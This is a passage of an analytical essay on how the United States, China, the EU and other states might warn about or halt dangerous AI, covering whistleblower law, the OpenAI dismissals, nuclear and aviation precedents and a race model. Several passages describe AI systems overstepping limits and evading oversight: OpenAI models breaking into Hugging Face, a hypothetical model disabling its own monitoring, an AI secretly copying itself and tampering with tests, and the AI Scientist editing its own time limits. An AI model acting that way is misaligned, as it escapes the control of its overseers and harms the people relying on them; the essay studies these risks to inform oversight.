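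The rulings reflect a fear of unemployment that has grown quickly. Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* describes how it has spread over two years from ordinary people to policy experts and, as far as outsiders can tell, senior party officials. The party now worries about the public's anxiety as well as the job losses. It evidently will restrain AI when it sees a threat to social stability. But mass unemployment is a familiar threat that officials can watch develop, and a misaligned AI might not give them comparable warning.

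### What the public wants

Americans are generally more suspicious of AI than Chinese people are. Polls have repeatedly found that Americans are sceptical of AI and don't want data centres near their homes. In China, policymakers and the public have both expressed a lot of optimism about it, according to The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026). People can share this optimism and still fear that AI will take their jobs.

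Public opinion should matter more in the United States, where voters can remove politicians who ignore it, but so far it has produced few laws on AI. Both main parties want to beat China, and a politician who proposes a pause risks seeming weak. If suspicion of AI continues to grow, even candidates who are not worried about extinction may find that restricting AI wins votes. This could happen too late, though, because voters usually react to harm they can see.

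Chinese leaders don't face competitive elections, so they could halt a popular product without losing office, but they could also ignore a public that wanted AI stopped. Their concern about unrest gives people some influence, but mostly over problems they already feel in their daily lives.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

A government that feared losing the race might refuse to stop a dangerous project unless its rival stopped too. This is a practical problem because Trump's condition is that guardrails must not leave the United States far behind, and only an understanding with China could reliably meet that condition.

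American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Asia Society describes this as the only concrete agreement about AI that the two countries have reached. The Geneva talks ended when the American administration changed, partly because diplomats without technical expertise or authority over AI models had run them.

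Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026, and the two countries agreed to set up a new government dialogue. China announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but the United States had issued no statement of its own when the Asia Society published its analysis. The Americans may have been less committed, or they may only have been undecided about which agency should be in charge.

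The Asia Society expects any arrangement to take at least one or two years and to begin with cyberattacks and biological weapons, which both governments already recognise as threats. It thinks the talks would reach loss of control and self-improving AI only in the most optimistic scenario. The talks would therefore probably address the danger most relevant to human survival last, and AI may improve a lot in the meantime.

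Sheehan proposes a more modest approach that he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce risks for its own reasons and share some methods of testing for dangerous abilities, such as evading human control. He would share a technique even with an adversary if it made models 25% safer and only 2% more capable. He opposes giving China access to American chips in exchange for safety measures, because a government that tested its models only as a concession would probably do it badly.

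American and Chinese officials could ask each other detailed questions about how they test for loss of control. The answers would show whether anyone on the other side had thought seriously about it, so neither side would have to trust the other's promises. If each learned that the other had working tests and people with the authority to act on them, it would have less reason to assume that stopping a dangerous project would let a reckless rival take the lead.

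## Openness, whistleblowing and the record with other dangerous technologies

A government can stop a dangerous AI project only if news of the danger reaches someone with the power to act. People who favour the United States often argue that such news is more likely to come out there, because reporters, courts, independent researchers and former employees can expose mistakes that a company or an official would rather hide. The economist Amartya Sen made a similar argument about famine. He observed that no major famine had struck an independent democracy with a reasonably free press, and he argued that this was because newspapers report the first deaths and voters punish a government that ignores them.

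### How a warning becomes a decision

Suppose an engineer notices that a new model has switched off part of its own monitoring. The engineer has to recognise that this is a problem and report it. Then managers have to take the report seriously, or outsiders have to find out some other way, and someone with authority has to order a halt. The typical obstacles to these steps differ from country to country.

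| Step | Usual obstacle in the United States | Usual obstacle in China |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer recognises the danger | Rushed testing before a release | Rushed testing, and fewer safety specialists to ask |
| The engineer tells a manager | Fear of losing a job or valuable shares | Fear of becoming known as a troublemaker |
| The manager tells executives or officials | Delay costs money | Local officials often hide bad news from Beijing |
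| Outsiders find out and check | Confidentiality agreements and trade secrets | Censorship and punishment for speaking publicly |
| Someone orders a halt | Unclear legal powers, lobbying and a divided Congress | Leaders can act quickly but may want to catch up first |

The argument for openness depends mostly on the fourth step. If managers ignore the engineer, the engineer can tell other people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a regulator, a reporter, a court and an outside scientist each have a 30% chance of getting the warning through. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. A country with a single official channel would need that channel to work about 76% of the time to do as well. The real advantage is smaller, because one confidentiality agreement can block several channels at once.

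### What American staff can say

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but training a dangerous model is usually legal. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and other companies complained about this gap in an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public.

California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. The law protects employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and give whoever reported a concern monthly updates on the investigation. Illinois's SB 315 has similar provisions. However, Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the California law narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards. The final text covers employees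 whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer on another team who finds a problem may have no protection. The law also doesn't protect someone who goes to a newspaper.

Company policies sometimes go further. The Future of Life Institute rated nine companies' whistleblowing policies on 29 criteria, each scored from 0 to 10. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. xAI averaged 1.0, much closer to Alibaba's 0.5 and the zeros for DeepSeek and Z.ai. The institute gave a zero wherever it found no information, so the Chinese scores mean that outsiders can't find a policy, though staff may have one. Among the American companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI publish their policies. None of the nine promises to monitor for retaliation for a year after an investigation ends.

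Meta's written policy scored reasonably well, but the institute's experts marked the company down for how it treats critics. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, signed a non-disparagement agreement when she left, then published a critical memoir in 2025. Meta went to an emergency arbitrator, who barred her from promoting the book or disparaging the company. She faces a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. She was still able to testify to the Senate that April, so the agreement has kept her from speaking to the public more than to officials. Her complaints were not mainly about AI safety, but her case could easily discourage a researcher who is thinking of leaving Meta's AI team from criticizing the company.

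### The OpenAI dismissals

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reported that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The company had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. OpenAI had some reason to worry about leaks, since authorities arrested one of its engineers around the same time on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room.

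The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate its models' break-in at Hugging Face. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored. The three wrote in a letter that he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

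Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can break a rule about secrets while doing honest safety work. OpenAI has not said publicly what information it thinks they mishandled, and some of the evidence may be gone because the messages were set to disappear. Whichever account is closer to the truth, their former colleagues at OpenAI now have to consider that they could lose their jobs for consulting an outside expert.

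The dispute did become public quickly. The three posted their letter, the press covered both sides, and 20 House Democrats sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions on 29 October. The letter also describes a warning that had failed months earlier, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026). Two employees had told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed.

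Better monitoring might have prevented the incident. When OpenAI later replayed it with new monitors, the monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. OpenAI disclosed what had happened and let METR investigate, and the lawmakers say the company has since paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. American openness therefore did little to get the first warning past OpenAI's executives, but it probably helped produce a serious response afterwards.

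Public warnings do not always lead to action. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months, gave up his shares, and wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several former colleagues, including Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, counted dozens of members of Congress calling for urgent action, but found no sign that Republican leaders considered the matter pressing. The House was due to sit for only four more days before the elections. Coxon's next prominent hearing was before New York's city council, whose speaker had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

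### Speaking up in China

Little is known about how staff at Chinese AI companies raise concerns. Alibaba's code of ethics tells employees to report violations to a compliance officer and promises not to retaliate. The Future of Life Institute found no public record of any whistleblower, retaliation or dispute over confidentiality agreements at DeepSeek or Z.ai. Staff there may have had no serious complaints, or may have been afraid to make them public.

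The Chinese government does want some kinds of warning. In 2019 the State Council, China's cabinet, told regulators to set up systems for insiders to report serious violations and major hidden dangers, with large rewards and strict protection. The guidance was written for industry in general, but an engineer worried about an AI model could cite it.

Some people suggest that a Chinese engineer can raise concerns with the party but not with the public. A private report might work better than a press leak in the United States because it would not embarrass the people who can halt a company, but only if lower officials passed it on to them.

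China's early handling of COVID-19 is the best-documented test. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built a computer system through which hospitals could report unusual infections directly to Beijing, so that local officials could not hide them. In December 2019, Wuhan's hospitals deferred to local health officials instead. National officials learned of the outbreak only after someone leaked internal notices online, The New York Times reported in 2020.

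On 30 December 2019 the Wuhan doctor Li Wenliang warned former classmates in a private chat group about patients with a SARS-like illness. Police reprimanded him four days later. On 14 January 2020 the head of the National Health Commission privately told provincial officials that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS, according to internal documents obtained by the Associated Press. The public did not hear that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January. Three days later the government locked down Wuhan, a city of 11 million, which shows how fast it can act once its leaders decide to.

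Americans had access to much better information by then, but their government still reacted slowly. President Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward on 7 February that the virus was deadlier than flu, but played down the danger in public. He declared a national emergency on 13 March.

In August 2021 an employee of the Chinese technology company Alibaba accused her manager and a client of sexual assault. Alibaba acted only after she posted the accusation on its internal network and it spread across Chinese social media. It fired the manager, but in November it also fired her for "spreading false information", along with ten colleagues who had publicised the case. An engineer who saw this might reasonably conclude that only public complaints get a response, and that making one would end their career.

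Rewarding officials for safety can help, but it also gives them a reason to hide accidents. From 2004, China set each province ceilings for accidental deaths, and officials could miss out on promotion if their province exceeded one. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang (2017) found that reported deaths tended to fall just below the ceiling, which suggests that officials adjusted the numbers. In their earlier study, *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, they found that workers at politically connected Chinese companies died in accidents at two to three times the rate at other companies. The difference was smaller where promotions depended on safety, so the targets may also have saved some lives.

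Chinese companies are more open than American ones with their models' weights. Publishing the weights lets outsiders run experiments that they could run on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models only with the company's permission. But outsiders can't learn from the weights what a model did inside the company or whether managers ignored a warning about it.

### Warnings before the accident

Nuclear power allows a fairly direct comparison between an open society and a closed one. In both, engineers knew about the fault before the accident.

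On 28 March 1979, a valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Much the same thing had happened at an Ohio plant in September 1977, though without serious damage. In early 1978, an engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned that operators needed clearer instructions, but his warning got lost inside the company and never reached Three Mile Island.

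The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 had control rods with graphite tips, which could briefly speed up the reaction when operators inserted the rods to stop it. Tests at a similar reactor in Lithuania had revealed this in 1983. The designers did not correct the fault before the accident, and the operators at Chernobyl did not understand the danger when they pressed the shutdown button.

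The American company faced no censorship, but its warning also failed. Chernobyl was far more destructive, partly because the Soviet Union had built a less stable reactor without a full containment building. Soviet secrecy made these design choices harder to challenge, but two accidents are too few to show how much of the difference came from the political system.

American regulators missed a chance to prevent the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX. After the first crash, which killed 189 people in Indonesia in October 2018, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the model could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime unless Boeing fixed it. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash, in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killed 157 people.

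China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the Ethiopian Airlines crash. The United States waited until 13 March, after most other countries had acted. The Chinese regulator cited the similarities between this crash and an earlier one, and its policy of zero tolerance for safety hazards, while the US Federal Aviation Administration wanted more data. China's decision was correct, and it shows that an authoritarian government can be the more cautious one. But grounding a foreign manufacturer's aircraft during a trade dispute was also easier for Beijing than for Washington, because Boeing is a major American exporter and employer. The comparable test for AI would be whether each government would halt a leading developer of its own, such as DeepSeek in China or OpenAI in the United States.

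### Correction afterwards

Openness made more difference once something had gone wrong. The operators of Three Mile Island gave confused and overly reassuring statements, but the public knew about the accident the same day. A presidential commission published its findings within seven months, including how the warning had been lost, and by the end of 1979 the industry had created a body to inspect its own plants.

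Soviet authorities waited about 36 hours to evacuate Pripyat, the city beside Chernobyl. They announced the accident on 28 April, after a Swedish power station detected the fallout. That August they gave foreign experts a surprisingly detailed account, but it mostly blamed the operators. In 1992, international experts revised that account and put much more of the blame on the reactor's design.

The Soviet Union hid an accident at a biological weapons plant for much longer. On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and at least 66 people died. Officials blamed contaminated meat and the KGB seized hospital records, though two local pathologists hid some of their evidence from the KGB. President Boris Yeltsin, who was the region's party chief in 1979, acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992.

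American laboratories have also made serious mistakes. For more than a decade, the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah sent nearly 200 laboratories anthrax samples that it wrongly believed it had killed with radiation. A private laboratory in Maryland discovered in May 2015 that its sample was alive, and the Pentagon told the public within days. Nobody is known to have fallen ill. Openness did not prevent the mistake, but independent testing found it and publicity made it hard to ignore.

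Military secrecy can remove much of this advantage. About 6,000 sheep died near Dugway in March 1968 after the Army tested nerve gas there. The Army denied responsibility, and a report linking the gas to the deaths did not become public until 1998, a longer delay than at Sverdlovsk. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) found that American nuclear forces had come close to serious accidents and often failed to learn from them. If the US government moved the most advanced AI work into a classified project, reporters and outside researchers could no longer follow it as it became most dangerous.

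China's aviation record suggests that a country can make a dangerous technology safer without a free press. Its airlines had a poor safety record in the early 1990s and one of the world's best by the 2010s. But China's aviation regulator has not shown that it will be open about a domestic failure. After a China Eastern flight crashed in March 2022, killing 132 people, the regulator declined a request to release its findings, saying in 2025 that disclosure could endanger national security and social stability.

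### Sharing safety methods with a rival

Chinese aviation improved partly because Boeing and the FAA helped train its pilots and regulators. A closed country can therefore benefit from what an open one has learned, at least when the two cooperate.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied the nuclear equivalent in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). One of his examples is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. In the early 1960s American officials spoke publicly about these locks so that the Soviet Union would learn of the idea and build its own.

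Ding argues that the right way to share a safeguard depends on how complicated it is. A rival can copy a simple safeguard from a general description. More advanced safeguards depend on practical knowledge that is hard to write down, so scientists from both countries need to work together long enough to trust each other. American and Russian weapons laboratories did this in the 1990s. Cooperation with China was much more limited, partly because American officials feared giving away secrets.

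A Chinese AI company can already repeat the safety tests that American companies publish. The judgement needed to interpret the results would be harder to pass on, as would a method that worked only on one company's training system. The further useful safety knowledge spreads, the less the builder's country should matter, because American openness would make Chinese AI safer too.

### When there is no second chance

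Aviation became safe through decades of investigating crashes and grounding similar aircraft while engineers fixed the fault. Yudkowsky and Soares's point about trial and error applies here, because a misaligned takeover might leave nobody to investigate it, even in a country with a free press.

An AI could also conceal its own faults, which a reactor cannot do. Radiation from Chernobyl reached Sweden, so Moscow could not hide the accident. An AI that was secretly copying itself inside a company might produce no signal that a foreign observer could detect, and it could interfere with the tests and reports that its developers relied on.

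Smaller failures could still give people a chance to learn. The United States responded to one of them, the Hugging Face break-in, roughly as advocates of openness would hope. If superintelligence arrives after several more such incidents, a country that discloses and investigates them should be better prepared. If a capable AI instead behaves well until it can no longer be stopped, only warnings given before the first disaster can help. The American record is least reassuring on warnings of this kind. The engineer's memo before Three Mile Island, the FAA's estimate for the 737 MAX and the two OpenAI employees' complaint were all correct, but in each case the people who could have acted on them carried on as before.

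## Developers in states other than the United States and China

An open society does not seem to be enough to produce careful AI developers. France has a free press, independent courts and competitive elections, and it belongs to the European Union, which has the strictest binding rules on frontier AI. Yet France's leading developer, Mistral, scored lowest of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2026, with 0.33 out of 4.3, behind all three Chinese companies.

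### Why Mistral scored so badly

The Future of Life Institute's experts failed Mistral in five of the six domains and gave it a D- in the sixth, information sharing. Mistral had published no safety framework and offered the experts almost nothing to assess on dangerous abilities. Its models also did much worse than most on standard safety benchmarks, so missing documents don't explain the whole result.

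The experts thought Mistral was the most dismissive of the nine companies about frontier risks. Its leaders had set out no strategy for alignment or control and consistently played the risks down, so the company is unlikely to prepare for them.

Mistral's grade calls for some caution, partly because the company did not answer the institute's survey. The institute also did not choose companies on ability alone, because it wanted at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral has never had the world's strongest model, and skipping a test of whether a model can do AI research unaided matters less when the model is weaker. The grade is therefore better evidence that Mistral is unprepared for the risks of building a dangerous model than that its current models are dangerous. Mistral is also only one company, so its grade is weak evidence about other European developers.

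### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since 2 August 2025, developers have had to notify the European Commission when they know they are building such a model, and to assess and reduce its risks. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), those risks include loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

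Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. According to Stelling and colleagues, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. Most relevant developers, including Mistral, have signed, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Mistral may therefore have given the office an unpublished framework, which the institute's experts could not have credited.

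The Commission could not punish anyone under these rules until 2 August 2026. Now it can demand documents, get access to a model to test it, and order a company to reduce a risk, as WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) sets out. It can even have a model withdrawn from the market. The largest possible fine is:

maximum fine = the greater of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover

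The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined €1.5 billion, whereas California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation.

The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence two months before the European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act began, so Mistral's grade does not show whether enforcement works. The Commission may have too few staff to use these powers well. The unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 staff when enforcement started (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The think tank Pour Demain recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

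The EU also depends on companies to tell it what has gone wrong. After two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. The Commission has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to *EU AI Regulation Enters the "Substantive Enforcement" Phase* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

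These rules apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its head office is, so they don't make European developers safer than others. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that OpenAI and Anthropic are both covered. If the law works, it should improve American and Chinese models as well as Mistral's.

A European developer might still be easier to stop. The Commission can keep an American model off the European market, but an American company could train a dangerous system at home and use it internally without offering it to Europeans. Mistral's head office and many of its staff are in Paris, where French and European authorities could enforce an order directly. Such an order would help only if officials found out about the danger in time, and it would not make Mistral's engineers more careful.

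### Britain and the problem of giving a company a nationality

UK AISI is one of the world's leading government testers of frontier models and had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. Unlike the EU, however, Britain has relied mainly on agreements with companies rather than legal powers. UK AISI's tests have helped developers in several countries find weaknesses, so its benefits, like those of EU law, extend beyond local companies.

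Britain also hosts Google DeepMind, which most comparisons count as American, though it could count as British for some purposes. Google bought the company in 2014, and DeepMind's founders then spent years asking for more legal independence. Google ended those talks in 2021, according to The Wall Street Journal.

| What one looks at | Country for Google DeepMind | Why it matters for safety |
|---|---|---|
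| Ownership | United States | Alphabet's executives control the budget and can overrule local managers |
| Head office | United Kingdom | Britain can regulate the London office and protect its whistleblowers |
| Researchers | United Kingdom, United States and others | Their skill and caution affect how well the model is aligned |
| Main computing sites | Mostly the United States | Someone there can physically switch the machines off |
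| Legal jurisdiction | Several at once | Each government can enforce only some kinds of order |

Counting Google DeepMind as British instead of American narrows the gap between American companies and the rest in the safety index, even though no company's safety practices change. With Google DeepMind counted as American, the five American companies average 1.78 and the other four average 0.64, a gap of 1.14 points. If it counts as British, the American average falls to 1.73, the average for the rest rises to 0.91, and the gap shrinks to about 0.82. Google DeepMind would then be the only British company in the index, and its score of 2.01 is above the American average.

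A developer's ownership probably affects a decision to halt a dangerous model more than the location of its head office does. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, can stop a release without the agreement of senior executives. Its experts also saw a gap between the public warnings of Demis Hassabis, who runs the company from London, and Google's political behavior.

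American law can also apply to people working in Britain. An order like the one that cut off Anthropic's foreign staff in June 2026 could bar many of Google DeepMind's London researchers from the model they were building. Britain could do little about it if the model's weights were on servers in the United States.

### Other states

Companies elsewhere train capable models, but none has had the world's strongest. What is known of their safety practices is patchy.

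In the Gulf, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute publishes the weights of its Falcon models, and the Emirati company G42 has a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues gave G42 25% for naming someone in a role close to senior risk officer, compared with 75% for Anthropic and zero for the median company. Saudi Arabia's state-owned Humain develops the ALLaM Arabic models, and the country's AI ethics principles are voluntary.

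AI in the Gulf can also be hard to assign to one country. OpenAI is a partner in a large data centre project in Abu Dhabi that depends on American export licences for its chips. An American company could therefore run its models at a site that Emirati authorities would control, while the US government would control the supply of new chips.

South Korea has gone further than most countries in regulating AI by law. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and requires developers to assess and reduce risks throughout the life of any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is ten times the EU's and well above what Korean developers had used by then. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage are building large models with state support. Naver, which makes the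 HyperCLOVA models, published a safety framework in 2024.

Japan has had a government AI safety institute since 2024, and in 2025 it passed an AI law that relies on cooperation and has no penalties. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, works on systems that automate scientific research, including research on AI. In 2024 its system, the AI Scientist, sometimes edited its own code to extend the time limit when an experiment ran too long. Sakana published the finding and recommended isolating such systems from the outside world. The edits were harmless, but a stronger system that changed its own limits could be much harder to control.

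India's best-known developer is Sarvam AI, which the government chose in 2025 to build a national model. India set up an AI safety institute that year, and its November 2025 guidelines rely on existing laws rather than a new AI law. Israel has also preferred voluntary and sector-by-sector rules. AI21 Labs trains its own models there, and Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has offices in Tel Aviv and Palo Alto. The company announced in 2024 that its first product would be a safe superintelligence, but the announcement isn't evidence that it can build one.

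Russia's main developers are the state-controlled bank Sber, which makes GigaChat, and the internet company Yandex. Sanctions limit their access to advanced chips. Russian companies began signing a voluntary code of AI ethics in 2021, but there is little public evidence of how Sber or Yandex would deal with a model that resisted control.

### Do weaker states have more reason to be cautious?

A country that can't win a race to superintelligence shares the danger but has little to gain. If rushing added five percentage points to the chance of human extinction, an American or Chinese leader might accept that to get ahead, but a Kenyan or Finnish leader would get almost nothing in return for the same risk.

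Some governments do act as this argument predicts. In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries, including Kenya and Finland, and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the President of Finland published. They asked for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore creating an international institution that could verify compliance and call states together when a model crossed an agreed threshold of ability.

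The United Arab Emirates and Canada are exceptions to this pattern, because both signed although they have developers to promote. France, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and Israel also have developers, and were not on the September list.

France shows how hopes for a national champion can weaken a government's caution. In late 2023, during the final negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the most general models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral, a French AI company, had lobbied against strict rules. A government that thinks one of its companies might catch up can behave like a competitor even without a good chance of winning.

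Companies that are behind may also be less careful about safety. They usually have less money for safety staff, and testing takes time they need to catch up. DeepSeek and Mistral, which trail the leaders in ability, come last in the safety index, which is consistent with this. But richer companies can more easily afford safety research, and weaker models need less of it, so the scores do not show that falling behind made any company careless.

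The argument for caution is mostly about governments and the reply is mostly about companies, so both could be right. A weaker state might push sincerely for international limits while its own developers did very little. Such a state may contribute most to human survival as a supplier or negotiator. The Netherlands, for example, has no leading frontier developer, but the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so a treaty limiting AI training would be easier to enforce with Dutch help.

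### The Paris Call

Governments and developers both signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere and Sakana AI. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but not Sakana AI.

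Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions. Google DeepMind is based in a country that signed, the United Kingdom, but its parent company did not sign.

The signatories agreed to develop a common way of evaluating frontier models, covering misalignment and loss of control as well as misuse. They promised to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and build systems for sharing early warnings. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers promised to disclose known risks and support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them a lot of discretion.

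The declaration's most relevant promise for preventing a takeover is that developers will have ways to shut their models down, "including during training and internal use". Many laws barely cover those stages. The declaration does not specify how much risk is too much, when a company must shut a model down, or what happens if the company refuses. The French safety group CeSIA said the agreement lacked effective enforcement. Britain hopes to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026).

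Mistral can use the declaration to show that its July grade is out of date. It has now promised to work on clear responsibilities for safety, adequate resources and independent oversight, and outsiders can check all three if it publishes the details. The shutdown promise covers only operations within a developer's control, so it excludes downloaded copies of Mistral's many open-weight models.

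## Whether an American lead makes the outcome safer

A company loses less by shutting down a dangerous model when nobody is close behind it. With a year's lead, for example, it could spend ten months studying a worrying model and still release it first. This is a reason to want the United States ahead even if its developers are no wiser than China's.

### The case for a lead

Anthropic relied partly on this argument in May 2026, when it called for an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It expects that in a close race, companies would be tempted to cut corners and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also thinks talks with Beijing about AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead.

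The American lead over China is now four to eight months. To widen it, Anthropic wants Washington to stop chip smuggling, block Chinese companies from using American chips in foreign data centres, and deter distillation. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another estimate is that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry.

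The argument that an American lead makes the outcome safer assumes that the United States can keep its lead, that its companies will use it to proceed more cautiously, and that the effort to stay ahead won't make other countries more reckless.

Anthropic has used a lead this way at least once, when it limited Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026. The partners used the model to repair their own software, and Anthropic says Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese open-weight model that matched Mythos 5 at hacking, did not come out until October, so the partners had several months to prepare. Studying a model with dangerous goals of its own might take much longer.

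### Amodei's plan to slow down

Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies should slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development. The break-in at Hugging Face also alarmed him. He worries that within six to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

He thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He also thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He proposes that companies let in outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that their governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

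But in a passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects, which "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". With a lead of four to eight months, they would need a longer lead or a deal with China to take an extra year or two.

In his November essay, Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily.

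Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the longer wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months if the wait began in January 2027 and covered every improvement. The 14-day version would delay it by about two weeks. Both estimates are very uncertain.

Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, thinks the risk will become very small only after many years of slower development. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to reach a deal with China. But if talks failed and China was determined to race, he would fall back on an American lead and have American companies continue as slowly as they could without losing.

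Leavy (2026) makes the opposite complaint in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. On Lifland's estimate, the 60-to-90-day wait would use up between a quarter and a half of the current American lead, a real loss that would still leave the United States ahead.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how competition affects safety. Each of *n* teams has an ability *c*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

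A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's abilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The follower has no reason to overtake as long as:

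s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the follower, so it sets its safety level, *s*, at the lead divided by the enmity (Δ/*e*), up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, its safety level is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. Doubling the lead to 0.4 cuts the risk to 20%. Keeping the lead at 0.2 and doubling the enmity to 1 raises the risk to 80%.

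The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to a few cases. It gives the risk of disaster averaged over all the abilities the teams might have.

| Teams | μ | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any ability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all abilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
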